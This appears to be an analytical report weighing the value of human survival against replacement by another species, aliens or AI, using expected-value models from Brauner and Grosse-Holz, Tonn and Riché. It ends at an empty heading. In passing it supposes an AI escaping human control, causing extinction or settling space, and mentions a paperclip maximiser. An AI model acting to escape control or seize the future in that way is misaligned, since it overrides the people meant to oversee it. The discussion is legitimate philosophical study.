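# Whether human survival improves the odds of good long-run outcomes, compared with another lineage taking humanity's place

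## What is being compared

Human extinction would not necessarily end intelligent life. A disaster could kill every human and leave most other life intact. An engineered pandemic, for example, would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related animals, as the philosopher Andreas Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023). The Earth would remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and in that time another animal might evolve the intelligence to build a technological civilisation and leave the planet. Extraterrestrials might settle the stars that humans would otherwise have reached. If an artificial intelligence outside human control caused the extinction, it might settle space itself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider all of these possibilities in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. If any of them is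 likely, the value of human survival depends partly on what would take humanity's place.

Most arguments for preventing extinction rest on the assumption that without humanity the universe stays morally empty, as Tabarrok observed in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* (2022). His example is a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the moral difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys the whole human future. Tabarrok replies that most of this extra loss disappears if another civilisation would take humanity's place. The relevant measure is then humanity's "value-over-replacement", a phrase from sports statistics for what a player adds beyond what an ordinary substitute would.

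### Lineages, survival and replacement

In this report, a *lineage* is any line of descent that could produce a technological civilisation. Humans and their descendants form one lineage. The other possible lineages are another Earth species, extraterrestrials and artificial intelligence.

*Human survival* means that humans, or their biological or digital descendants, continue and keep control of their future. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but with billions of minds running on computers, copied long before from human beings and still psychologically much like them. Many people would hesitate to call that extinction. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill also count non-biological descendants as human, provided that their moral status is at least comparable to that of humans.

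Brauner and Grosse-Holz's term "(post-)human" space colonisation includes cases in which humanity has lost control to an artificial superintelligence that then spreads through space. Under the definition used here, those cases are *replacement*, because another lineage comes to use resources that humanity would have used had it survived. An alien civilisation in a galaxy that humans could never have reached does not count as a replacement.

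What counts as humanity depends on why one cares about its survival. Mogensen points out that someone who wants to conserve humanity as an existing thing of value will look for descendants with similar minds and bodies, and may regard radically altered ones as a loss. Someone who cares about which values govern the future can accept very strange descendants, as long as they changed for good reasons. This concern with values makes it worth comparing lineages, since an attachment to humanity as such would settle the matter at once in humanity's favor.

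Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge the future by *reflected values*, the values a person or group would hold after learning more and thinking longer under good conditions. They don't use present values because these may contain mistakes, as past values evidently did. People differ on what good conditions for reflection are. Some would want to become much more intelligent and spend millions of years in philosophical discussion before settling on any values, while others would keep most of their moral intuitions and only correct their factual beliefs.

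### Why space settlement dominates the sum

Most writers on this question judge outcomes by the welfare they contain, add that welfare up across all beings, and give a life in the distant future the same weight as a life now. With those assumptions, the number of lives matters enormously. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimated how many there could be if civilisation stays on Earth, fills the Solar System or spreads across the Milky Way. Greaves and MacAskill tabulate the results in round powers of ten:

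| Extent of settlement | Centuries (biological life) | Lives per century (biological life) | Total lives (biological) | Total lives (digital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

About 10¹¹ people have lived so far. The expected number of future lives is an average of the possible totals, weighted by probability, and the largest totals dominate it. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, a billion billion times the total if humanity stays on Earth. Even a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the average. So in practice, when these writers discuss the value of the future, they mean the value of futures in which somebody settles space.

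The sum depends on small probabilities of enormous outcomes. Greaves and MacAskill sympathise with readers who are uneasy about this, and they also run their calculations with the Earth-bound figure of 10¹⁴ lives. These figures count lives but don't measure how well they go, and if the lives are bad, a larger future is worse than a smaller one.

Greaves and MacAskill call the non-existence of humanity a "persistent state" because the chance that humans would evolve a second time is minuscule. That is surely right about humans, but it doesn't mean that the absence of any civilisation would persist. If nearly all value comes from settled space, the absence of any civilisation is what would make extinction so bad.

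### Three questions that come apart

People who ask whether the human future will be good may be asking whether it is more likely to be good than bad, whether it is good in expectation, or whether it is better than what would replace it.

Suppose an empty universe is worth 0, and the future has a 40% chance of being very good, worth 100, and a 60% chance of being slightly bad, worth −5. The future is then more likely to be bad than good, but its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 5 = 37. Conversely, a future with a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −200 will very probably be good, but its expected value is −11.

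Brauner and Grosse-Holz's optimism is about expected value. They explain that it does not require believing that most futures will be good, only that the rather good futures hold more net value than the rather bad ones hold net disvalue. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* also concludes that the expected value depends mainly on tail outcomes, the extremes of the range. A reader can therefore accept that the expected value is positive and still think things will probably turn out badly.

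Neither figure is enough to show whether human survival is better than replacement. Suppose the human future is worth 37 in expectation, but extinction would be followed, with 80% probability, by a civilisation that reaches everything humans would have reached and whose future is worth 60. Extinction then has an expected value of 48, so human survival makes matters worse even though the human future is good. If the human future is instead worth −11, and there is an even chance of a successor whose future is worth −50, extinction has an expected value of −25 and survival is better, even though the human future is bad.

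Humanity's potential doesn't settle these questions. Parfit wrote that humanity's descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good", and Mogensen remarks that "might" falls far short of "will". A very good future may be possible but unlikely, and another lineage might also be able to achieve one.

There is also a dispute about whether expected value is the right guide. Richard Pettigrew, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues for decision rules that give extra weight to worse outcomes, and shows that such rules sometimes favour extinction. For example, a 55% chance of 100 and a 45% chance of −100 has an expected value of 10. Someone cautious enough to weight the bad outcome at 60% and the good one at 40% gets −20, and would prefer an empty universe, valued at 0. The same caution applies to a successor's future, so when replacement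 is likely, caution does not automatically count against human survival. Expected value remains the standard measure in the debate, and most of the disagreements can be put in those terms.

### The gain from survival

Let H be the expected value of the future that humanity would shape, and N the expected value of the future that another lineage would shape with the same resources. The gain from human survival is then

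**H − p·s·N**

The *replacement probability*, p, is the chance that another lineage settles space if humanity dies out. The *recovered share*, s, is the fraction of humanity's possible resources that the replacement would reach. If the replacement took 200 million years to evolve, some galaxies that humans could have reached would have receded out of range before it began to expand. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same subtraction with a single probability, which they allow to be lowered to account for late arrival. It helps to keep p and s separate because estimates of p rest mostly on biology and the frequency of civilisations, while estimates of s rest mostly on timing and cosmology. Where several lineages might step in, the last term becomes a sum of p·s·N terms, one for each lineage, with s as the share that lineage would get.

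With H at 100, N at 60, p at 0.5 and s at 0.8, the expected value of the future without humanity is 0.5 × 0.8 × 60 = 24, so the gain from human survival is 100 − 24 = 76. Someone who treated the universe without humans as empty would put the gain at 100.

If all lineages are equally good, N equals H and the gain from humanity's survival is H × (1 − p·s). When H is positive, survival still improves the outcome as long as p·s is below 1, meaning there is some chance that no other lineage comes or that the one that comes gets less than humanity would have. The gain is smaller than it would be in an otherwise empty universe. At p·s = 0.9, it is a tenth as large.

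Two readers of Tabarrok's essay discussed how much a tenfold cut matters. William Kiely replied that what humanity could create in the Solar System and its neighbourhood, before meeting anyone else, would still dwarf everything at stake on Earth today. Charlie Guthmann agreed but pointed out that the actual choice is between preventing extinction and other ways of improving the long-run future, such as work to prevent vast future suffering, and that a tenfold cut could change how these options rank. Both are correct. The cut matters little for whether extinction would be a catastrophe, but it matters a good deal for how much effort should go into preventing it.

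Replacement beats a good human future only if the successor is better by enough to make up for the chance that it never arrives, so N must exceed H divided by p·s. If p·s is 0.25, the successor's use of the same resources must be more than four times as valuable as humanity's.

The comparison depends on the signs of H and N as well as their sizes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call people who think H is positive *future optimists* and people who think it is negative *future pessimists*. If the two lineages would have equal value, a pessimist still finds survival bad, though less bad than if the universe would otherwise stay empty. A pessimist favours survival only if they expect successors to be sufficiently worse than humans. For example, if H is −10, N is −50 and p·s is 0.4, survival is better by 10.

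### Tonn's comparison

Bruce Tonn, a political scientist then at the University of Tennessee, gave an early version of this reasoning in *Futures sustainability* (2007), which was concerned with Earth life as a whole. The Sun will eventually destroy the Earth, and life can outlast the planet only if some intelligent species carries it to a new home outside the Solar System. Tonn calls this "transcending oblivion". He then considers the suggestion, common among people appalled by the damage humans do to other species, that Earth life would be better off if humans died out soon and made room for something wiser.

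The test uses three probabilities: that humans avoid extinction and complete the task, that new intelligent life evolves if humans die out, and that the new species then completes the task. Extinction makes completing the task more likely only if the product of the last two exceeds the first.

If humanity has a 20% chance of success, intelligence has a 50% chance of evolving again, and the new species would then have a 30% chance of success, the replacement route has a 15% chance overall, so human survival offers better odds. Replacement would offer better odds only if the new species had more than a 40% chance, twice humanity's own. Tonn thinks that such confidence is hard to justify, since a new intelligent species could as easily be worse than humans as better. If the two species have equal chances of success, human survival offers better odds whenever re-evolution is less than certain,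 however low those chances are. Tonn also doubts that re-evolution is likely, citing the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that human intelligence was an improbable accident.

If anything, the test favors extinction too much, because another species may still succeed if humans survive the present danger and fail later. In the example, survival now gives a 20% chance of human success plus, in the remaining 80% of cases, the same 15% chance for a successor, for a total of 32%. As long as human failure doesn't reduce the successor's chances, surviving for now always gives better odds. The argument for early extinction therefore needs a further premise, that humans would reduce those chances as they declined, for example by exhausting concentrated fuels or wiping out the animals from which a new intelligence might evolve. Tonn worries about both kinds of damage. Suppose humans have only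 a 10% chance, and successors would have 30% if humans vanished today but 20% after a long human decline. Survival then gives a total of 28%, slightly below the 30% from extinction today.

A second reason to lower our estimate of the successor's prospects is that human extinction would be evidence that intelligent species tend not to last. A reader called Nikola made this point in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay.

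In terms of H − p·s·N, Tonn's test assigns every success a value of 1 and every failure 0, and sets s at 1. It therefore ignores how good each civilisation's values are. A species that carried Earth life to the stars and filled them with misery would count as a full success. Accounting for values can change the verdict even when the probabilities stay the same. If humanity has a 20% chance of success and a successor has 15%, the successor wins if its success would be worth over a third more than humanity's. If success by either species would be worth −1, survival scores −0.20 and extinction −0.15, so survival is worse because humanity is more likely to reach the stars. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that humanity's descendants would probably hold values closer to those people would endorse on reflection than another lineage would, whereas Tabarrok sees too little evidence to expect humans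 to be far from average.

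## The argument that human descendants would share more of our considered values

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that future agents will shape the world to suit their own preferences, so the outcome will look best to us if those preferences resemble our reflected values. Those values come partly from human brains and human culture, which our descendants would inherit and extraterrestrials would not. Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't claim that humans are kinder than the members of another civilisation would be, writing that "we can only guess" whether others would be more or less compassionate or cooperative.

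The argument depends on how much control future agents will have, how their preferences will relate to ours, and whether their descent from us matters.

### Control over the future

Technology has made it easier for people to get what they want, including when they want to help. Someone who finds an injured stranger can call an ambulance instead of carrying the stranger home. Technology has also made it easier to cause harm, both deliberately, as with weapons of mass destruction, and as a by-product that nobody wanted for its own sake, as with factory farming. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to have far more powerful tools and conclude that those agents' preferences will largely determine how the future goes.

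The preferences that matter most here are *other-regarding*, meaning preferences about the world that people hold whether or not it affects them. These aren't always kind. Wanting enemy soldiers dead out of hatred, with nothing to gain, is other-regarding, while wanting them dead in order to win a war is self-regarding. But the welfare of the powerless depends on other-regarding preferences. For example, powerful agents might create digital minds as workers or experimental subjects, and such minds could vastly outnumber their makers.

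People's preferences may shape the future less than this suggests. Many large decisions today emerge from economic and political systems, with results that few individuals would have chosen. Competition might also weed out concern for others if agents who care only about expanding outcompete the rest. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that competition would favour patience over selfishness, because agents who want to do good in the distant future have strong reason to survive and gather resources in the meantime. Future generations might also agree to stop the competition. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, accepts Christiano's reasoning but points out that humane values have only mild control over the present world, and he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

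Tomasik's doubt matters a good deal for the comparison between lineages, because competition would act on extraterrestrials as well as on humans. If it left both with only a drive to expand, the two civilisations would end up much alike, and it would hardly matter which survived. The argument from similarity therefore works only if values still reflect their origins after millions of years.

### Why opposite values are unlikely

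A future agent's preferences can be parallel to our reflected values (they agree with ours), orthogonal (they concern things we are neutral about) or anti-parallel (they favor things we think are bad). These are points on a spectrum, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that few future agents would be near the anti-parallel end.

They first suppose that future agents care about moral reflection. These agents would have more intelligence and time for it than we do, and more philosophy to build on. They might also have new kinds of evidence, for example from machines that let one creature sample another's experiences. Their conclusions should then tend towards the ones we would reach ourselves.

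Values may drift if future agents don't reflect, or if reflection leads different people in different directions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think drifting values are still much more likely to become unrelated to ours than opposed to them, because there are vastly many things to care about and few are the exact reverse of what we care about. Suppose we would conclude on reflection that certain beings should be free. Future agents might easily not care about those beings, but it would be strange if they specifically wanted them to be unfree. Even a "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips, has no aversion to flourishing life.

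Brauner and Grosse-Holz regard sadism and hatred, which directly oppose a concern for welfare, as minority tastes. Most people would prefer others to be happy, all else being equal, and societies have laws against hurting people but none against helping them. If 5% of a population wanted to torment some powerless group and 95% opposed it, the law would usually keep the share who did so well below 5%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that the balance of good and bad preferences is hard to quantify.

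On their account, most of the suffering that humans cause comes from indifference. Slave owners wanted labour and farmers want cheap meat, and in both cases the side effects have done more harm than the intended effects have done good. A civilisation with orthogonal preferences could cause the same kind of harm on a larger scale if it used sentient workers and didn't care how they felt.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that resources aimed at creating happiness should produce much more of it than indifferent agents produce of either happiness or suffering by accident. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Only part of that supports conscious experience, and only a small part of conscious experience is very intense. A mind designed to be happy might get orders of magnitude more happiness from the same energy, so a modest amount of altruism could outweigh a great deal of indifference.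 A mind designed to suffer would be just as efficient, so it matters a great deal that few agents would want to make one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that human settlement of space has positive expected value on most welfare-based moral views, though not on an overwhelming majority. The main exceptions are suffering-focused views, which give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness.

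Extraterrestrials would also be unlikely to want the exact reverse of what we want, and a little altruism among them could do just as much good. So the rarity of anti-parallel values is a reason to raise our estimates of both H, the value of humanity's future, and N, the value of another lineage's future. Only the claim about human brains and culture is a reason to expect H to be higher than N.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz state that claim in one sentence and treat it as a reasonable assumption. If it is right, the size of the advantage should depend on which lineage replaces us. A technological species descended from chimpanzees would share far more of our brain structure than one descended from octopuses, and an extraterrestrial species might share none of it.

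### The model

In the notes to their article, Brauner and Grosse-Holz turn the argument into a small model. Let Vh be the value and Dh the disvalue in the human future, so that H = Vh − Dh. Let Vn and Dn be the same quantities for the other lineage's future. Two assumptions connect them:

- Vn/Dn = r × (Vh/Dh), with r between 0 and 1
- Vn + Dn = a × (Vh + Dh), with a between 0 and 1

The factor r caps the other lineage's *ratio* of value to disvalue at humanity's, on the grounds that the other lineage would care less about creating what we value and preventing what we think is bad. The factor a caps its *total* of value and disvalue at humanity's. Another lineage would spend more of its effort on things we consider neutral, so its future would probably contain less of both.

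The rest is algebra. Write k for the other lineage's ratio, r × (Vh/Dh). Since Vn = k × Dn, the total is (k + 1) × Dn, and so Dn = a(Vh + Dh)/(k + 1). Subtracting Dn from Vn gives

**N = a(Vh + Dh) × (k − 1)/(k + 1)**

The sign of N depends only on whether k is above or below 1. The gain from survival is H − p·N, where p already includes any allowance for late arrival.

They describe a future optimist, Chris, and a future pessimist, Ana. Suppose Chris expects 3 units of value and 1 of disvalue from the human future, Ana expects the reverse, and r, a and p are all 0.5. These numbers are only illustrative.

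| | Chris (optimist) | Ana (pessimist) |
|---|---|---|
| Human value and disvalue (Vh, Dh) | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Value of the human future (H) | 2 | −2 |
| Other lineage's ratio (k) | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Other lineage's value and disvalue (Vn, Dn) | 1.2, 0.8 | 0.29, 1.71 |
| Value of the other lineage's future (N) | 0.4 | −1.43 |
| Expected value after extinction (p·N) | 0.2 | −0.71 |
| Gain from survival (H − p·N) | 1.8 | −1.29 |

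If the universe would otherwise stay empty, the gain from human survival is 2 for Chris and −2 for Ana. The prospect of another lineage replacing humanity makes Chris slightly less keen on human survival and Ana considerably less opposed to it.

Ana must move in that direction for any values of r, a and p greater than 0 and no greater than 1. She thinks the human future contains more disvalue than value, and multiplying the ratio of value to disvalue by r cannot raise it. So k is below 1, N is negative, and subtracting N raises the gain. In other words, she used to think that extinction led to nothing, which she valued at 0, and now sees that it may lead to something worse.

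Chris can move either way because his ratio starts above 1 and r may or may not pull it below 1. With r at 0.2, k is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The other lineage's future then contains 0.75 of value and 1.25 of disvalue, so N is −0.5 and Chris's gain rises to 2.25. Survival is worth more to him than if the universe would otherwise stay empty, because it also prevents a bad successor. The turning point is r = 1/3, where the successor's value and disvalue cancel.

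With a and p still at 0.5, other values of r give these results:

| r | Chris's gain | Ana's gain | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | −1.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | −1.29 | 0.26 |
| 1/3 | 2.00 | −1.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 2.25 | −1.13 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column describes someone who gives Chris's and Ana's views equal credence. If the alternative were an empty universe, that person would put the gain at 0. Any r below 1 makes the gain positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach the same conclusion from their own rough estimates, in which pessimists shift considerably towards survival, optimists shift moderately away from it, and an evenly divided person ends up more in favour of survival.

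In the first row of the table, r is 1, so the other lineage produces the same mixture of good and bad as humanity, but half as much of it. Replacement by such a lineage already moves Ana from −2 to −1.5, and lowering r to 0.5 moves her only another 0.21. Most of her update therefore comes from the possibility that another lineage might bring about the bad future if humans went extinct, rather than from humans having better values by her standards. She would update towards survival even if she thought the other lineage somewhat better than humanity, up to an r of 3.

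Ana moves towards survival but is still far from favouring it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz write that someone like her should expect another lineage's future to be more negative than humanity's. In the example, however, it is less negative, at −1.43 against −2, because it contains only half as much of anything she cares about. They acknowledge in a note that their claim holds only where the two futures contain comparable amounts of value and disvalue. With r at 0.5, a would have to be above 0.7 for Ana to find the successor's future worse than the human one, and p × a would have to be above 0.7 for her to favour survival.

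The example also conflicts with the notes' explicit assumption that optimists and pessimists would rank possible futures in the same order. Chris ranks the human future above the other lineage's, and Ana ranks it below. When a is small, pessimists have a reason to prefer the more alien successor, since it leaves more of the universe neutral. As a approaches zero, so does N, and Chris and Ana are again comparing humanity with an effectively empty universe.

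The model matters most to people who are close to neutral about the human future. Someone who expects 9 units of value and 10 of disvalue puts H at −1. With r, a and p at 0.5, N is about −3.6 and the gain from survival is about +0.8, so this person should want humanity to survive even though they think the human future is slightly bad.

### How far the premise about human values holds

Humanity's whole advantage depends on r being below 1, so the argument needs a reason why it would be. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that several readers of an early draft disagreed on this point, imagining that the values they would hold after reflection would not depend on facts specific to humans. Someone who thinks that enough reflection would lead any intelligent being to the same moral conclusions should set r close to 1, at least for lineages that reflect.

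Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that it depends on the kind of reflection a person has in mind. A person who wants only factual corrections will probably carry more human psychology into the result than one who would rethink everything. So the strength of the argument varies from reader to reader, and it is weakest for people who are most willing to have their minds changed. (Whether values really do converge, and how much evolutionary origin affects them, is partly an empirical matter with its own evidence.)

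The argument still has some force for readers who are unsure whether values converge. Suppose Chris gives an 80% chance that all reflective lineages converge, so that r is 1, and a 20% chance that values depend heavily on origin, so that r is 0.2. His expected gain is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2.25 = 1.65, a little above the 1.5 he would get from certain convergence. Because human descendants do as well as another lineage in the first case and better in the second, he has a reason to prefer a human future, other things being equal. But the preference is weak, and it would disappear if he also saw a real chance that other lineages would do better than humans.

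A harder problem is that if values depend heavily on where reflection starts, humans may not agree with each other either. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the claim that only agents with human values can be trusted to run the far future. People who make that claim usually have AI in mind, but Carlsmith asks which parts of their reasoning don't also apply between one human and another. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering, often share a culture and a style of thinking as well as a biology. Yet with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Many human desires are also partial. If Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally, their shared biology doesn't make those aims coincide.

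Carlsmith calls the idea that humans would converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Without it, the reasons for not trusting aliens with the future may also apply to most other people, and finally to one's own future self, whose values could shift after a good book or a love affair. Carlsmith shows how easily this reasoning extends further than its users want, but does not share that distrust of other humans, and thinks a great many of them would do far better with the future than a paperclip maximiser.

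Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge part of this problem, allowing that human intuitions may not converge and that our descendants' values may drift at random. They add that digital minds could drift especially fast, because the structure of the physical brain would no longer keep them close to what human cultures have in common. But brain structure is one of the two things that are supposed to keep our descendants' values close to ours. If most future people are digital, as many of these writers expect, then over long periods that closeness may depend mostly on culture.

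Two humans could end up far apart on reflection and still be closer to each other than either is to an extraterrestrial, so the argument can hold despite a lot of human disagreement. But if the distances are nearly the same, r is nearly 1 and human survival has little advantage. The advantage is large only if different starting points separate humans from other lineages much more than they separate humans from one another or from their own descendants. That may well be true, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer no evidence for it.

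People with unusual values have another reason to doubt this argument. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that anyone whose values after reflection would conflict with those of most humans should expect future humans to sometimes do the opposite of what they would want. Such a person might have no more in common with humanity's descendants than with another lineage, and possibly less.

Lineages also differ in more than their values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine a civilisation of intelligent ants that coordinate better than humans do. Humans might then be more likely than the ants to lose control of an AI, and the result could be worse than anything the ants would have done with space. They set such cases aside because assessing them requires very specific judgements about hypothetical species. This reason is fair, but the claim that human values would serve us better also requires a judgement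 about hypothetical species.

### Could every lineage argue this way?

Suppose octopuses evolve a technological civilisation, and an octopus philosopher asks whether the future would go better with octopus descendants or with humans. The philosopher's considered values depend partly on octopus brains and culture. Octopus descendants would probably share more of those values than humans would, so the philosopher should prefer an octopus future. Each step is as good as the corresponding step in the human argument. The argument therefore doesn't seem to show which future is better, only that every lineage has grounds for favouring itself.

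The conclusion that a human future is better by human reflected values is compatible with the conclusion that an octopus future is better by octopus reflected values. They conflict only if "better" means better from a point of view that belongs to nobody in particular.

The philosopher Bernard Williams denied that the universe has a point of view. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams's position against later critics. On Williams's account, ethics comes from human beings, so it naturally gives them a central place. It is enough that humans matter more to us, whether or not they matter to the universe. Citing language, culture or rationality doesn't help justify the preference, on this view, because humans prize those things largely as their own, and it is an illusion to think that they are "being cheered on by the universe".

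Williams tested this on a story about aliens who are wiser and better than humans and conclude that the universe would improve if they removed human prejudices or humans themselves. Williams suspected that people who reject any special concern for their own species would have no good grounds for resisting. Others could resist out of loyalty, much as an ethnic or cultural group might resist absorption by a more powerful one. Grau notes that Williams knew how much lying and violence such loyalties have encouraged. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species membership is as arbitrary a basis for concern as race or sex. Grau replies that the "humanity" people care about is an everyday idea that already carries moral meaning and has little to do with the biological classification.

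Loyalty to humanity and similarity of values are different reasons to prefer human survival. If the aliens held exactly the values we would hold on reflection, Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument would give no reason to prefer humans to them, but loyalty still would. Someone who argues from similarity can nevertheless use Williams's claim that nobody ranks futures without relying on some values.

A commenter in the online discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?* uses that claim to answer the circularity objection. The question was whether human morality is in some deep sense better than that of the Kzinti, a fictional species that favours hierarchy and duels to the death. The commenter replied, "It is better in the sense that it is ours." Anyone deciding whether to help prevent a deadly pandemic needs some standard. Following Kzinti values or a coin toss instead of one's own values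 would also be a decision, and the person making it would need a reason they could accept. An octopus with the same problem would decide differently, but that doesn't make the human's decision a mistake.

This reply answers the charge of circularity well, but it doesn't follow that our values must favour our own lineage. A set of university teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, points out against Williams that humans also judge from a human point of view when they conclude that they are *not* more important than other creatures. If no cosmic standpoint exists, impartiality is as open to us as loyalty. Some people's considered values may include fairness between lineages, and for them, acting on their own values would mean treating other lineages fairly.

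On the other side, impartiality doesn't follow from the symmetry between humans and octopuses. In *Ethical credentials of partiality*, the philosopher John Cottingham questions the same step in arguments about individual people, which infer that everyone matters equally from an impersonal perspective because each person is special to themselves. He asks why it should be obvious that a spectator looking down on the planet would find no one more important than anyone else. Likewise, humans and octopuses could each prefer their own values without the two sets of values being equally good. Someone who wants to treat lineages impartially has to defend that as a moral commitment.

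One version of that commitment is impartial between *beings* and counts everyone's welfare equally, whatever their lineage. The welfare-based part of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case already does this. Someone who holds this view can prefer a human future if it would contain more welfare, but it is not enough for human descendants to share our values in general. They would have to produce more welfare than others would, and their similarity to us supports that only if human brains and culture make concern for welfare more likely than other origins do. By this standard, an extraterrestrial civilisation that cared about every sentient creature could be better than a human one, however strange its other tastes were.

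A more demanding version is impartial between values, and gives weight to what other reflective agents care about because they care about it. Christiano takes something like this attitude towards future civilisations on Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that he cares directly about other people's reflected values and is willing to discard merely idiosyncratic judgements. If the same attitude extends to extraterrestrials, a galaxy arranged as they would like it is worth something even if humans find the arrangement pointless. A model that scores N purely by overlap with our own preferences then leaves out part of what matters. Someone with this attitude is still acting on their own values, which include regard for other lineages' aims, so it doesn't help to reply that everyone must act on some values.

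An optimist who treats the two lineages' futures as equally good still gains from survival, though less. With r and a both at 1, Chris's gain is 1, compared with 1.8 in the first example. He no longer has a reason to expect humans to use the stars better than anyone else would, and for that he would need evidence about how humanity compares with other lineages. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* starts by assuming that we have no such evidence, and so gives a civilisation descended from humans the same expected value as any other.

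## The argument that another lineage would do about as well

This starting point, the mediocrity assumption, treats humanity as one draw from all the intelligent civilisations that might settle space. Maxime Riché, who wrote the 2025 series of posts, draws from it what he calls the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, that a civilisation descended from humans would produce about as much value per unit of resources as any other that reaches space. This means that N is close to H.

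Robert Wiblin shares this intuition. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he remarks that humans came out of a pool of possible civilisations, and that it isn't obvious whether history would have gone better or worse with intelligent lizards in their place.

Riché's pool contains civilisations whose futures could still turn out well or badly. He does not count an AI that has escaped its makers' control as a typical member of this pool, and he thinks releasing one would be strongly negative.

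### Why ignorance might make lineages equal

Riché argues that this holds even though we know a good deal about present-day humans, because we can barely predict how a founding species' traits will affect what its descendants do millions of years later. We could expect humanity's future to be much better or worse than average only if humanity were very unusual in some way whose long-run effects we understood.

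To take invented numbers, suppose the average civilisation's future is worth 100, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose also that the founding species' compassion has a correlation of 0.1 with the value of the future, and that humans are one standard deviation more compassionate than average. The best estimate for the human future is then 100 + 0.1 × 1 × 50 = 105. N is still about 95% of H, even though humans are unusually compassionate in this example.

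The result depends on how much futures vary in value as well as on how weak the correlation is. If a few futures are enormously better than the rest, the standard deviation might be 1,000, and the same correlation would put the human future at 200, so that N is only half of H. Riché stresses uncertainty about what human traits will lead to, which makes the lineages look more alike. But uncertainty about how good a future can be makes even a weak correlation matter a lot, so his conclusion is much weaker for anyone who expects a wide spread.

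One reader of the first post in the series suggests that if we have no idea how two futures compare, we may not be entitled to rank them at all, even as equal. The reader thinks that in that case we can't justifiably call preventing extinction good or bad overall. This would undermine Riché's estimate, but it would equally undermine any confident claim that humans would do better.

Another reader, an astrobiologist, worries that a civilisation might behave in complex ways without anyone in it being conscious. If only conscious beings matter, such a civilisation's future would be worth nothing. The mediocrity assumption does little to answer this worry. We could only have found ourselves in a conscious civilisation, so our being conscious is little evidence of how common consciousness is among the others. If 30% of the civilisations that might replace us lacked it, and the rest did as well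 as humans, N would be 70% of H.

### Contests that narrow the field

Riché also expects similarity because the civilisations that matter most may be less varied than people imagine. He weights each civilisation by the resources its descendants would take, which gives a lot of weight to species that expand early and none to those that never leave their planet. Within each civilisation, he looks for the people who would determine what it does with space, defined as the smallest group whose traits would give 80% of the predictive power of knowing everyone's traits. He thinks this group on Earth could be as few as 10 people influential in AI or as many as 10,000.

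In his account, these founders emerge from a sequence of contests in which the winner takes nearly everything.

| Competitors | Likely winners | Why the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemistries | Carbon-based life in water | Its civilisations claim resources before slower forms of life arrive |
| Planets | Worlds that stay habitable for billions of years | Intelligent life appears there sooner and more often |
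| Species | Large-brained, social land animals that hunt and learn from each other | The first technological species fills the best niches |
| Regions | Places with large early populations, energy and natural trade routes | Early power lets them dominate their neighbours |
| Countries | Those that value science and economic freedom | Wealth brings military and cultural influence |
| Firms | Large sellers of digital products | Network effects protect them, and they can afford to develop AI |
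| Individuals | Able, ambitious people near the centres of AI development | They influence the first superintelligent systems before others can |

Competition between biochemistries shows why a winner might take so much. Estimates of how often life leads to a spacefaring civilisation span dozens of orders of magnitude. If the rates for two biochemistries fall within that range, one will probably be thousands or millions of times higher than the other. The biochemistry with the higher rate will then produce more civilisations, and produce them earlier, leaving little for the rest.

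A planet can be too small or too large for intelligent life to evolve. A small planet cools quickly, which stops its tectonic plates from moving, and it loses its atmosphere. A large one may keep an atmosphere too thick for light to get through, and its gravity may prevent the evolution of animals big enough to have large brains.

Not all the contests are this decisive, and Riché thinks some might remove only a quarter of the competitors. He adds that evolution and economics may push different civilisations towards similar solutions, such as norms against cheating (the evidence for this bears on whether values depend on origin at all). He also argues that civilisations that cooperate badly are more likely to destroy themselves before they can spread into space.

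Riché says that this post reviews only the arguments for similarity. There are several arguments against it. The arguments from contests between regions, countries and firms all generalise from one planet, and the winners of any history would see it as a series of contests that favoured people like them. Most of the contests also select for ability. A large brain, a productive economy and a talent for engineering are useful for almost any purpose, and the classical and negative utilitarians in Carlsmith's example could share all of them and still want opposite things from the universe.

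The last contests might well select for values too, but the most obvious one is an appetite for power. If people who sought power successfully end up controlling every civilisation's future, H and N may be similar because both are disappointing.

### The estimate

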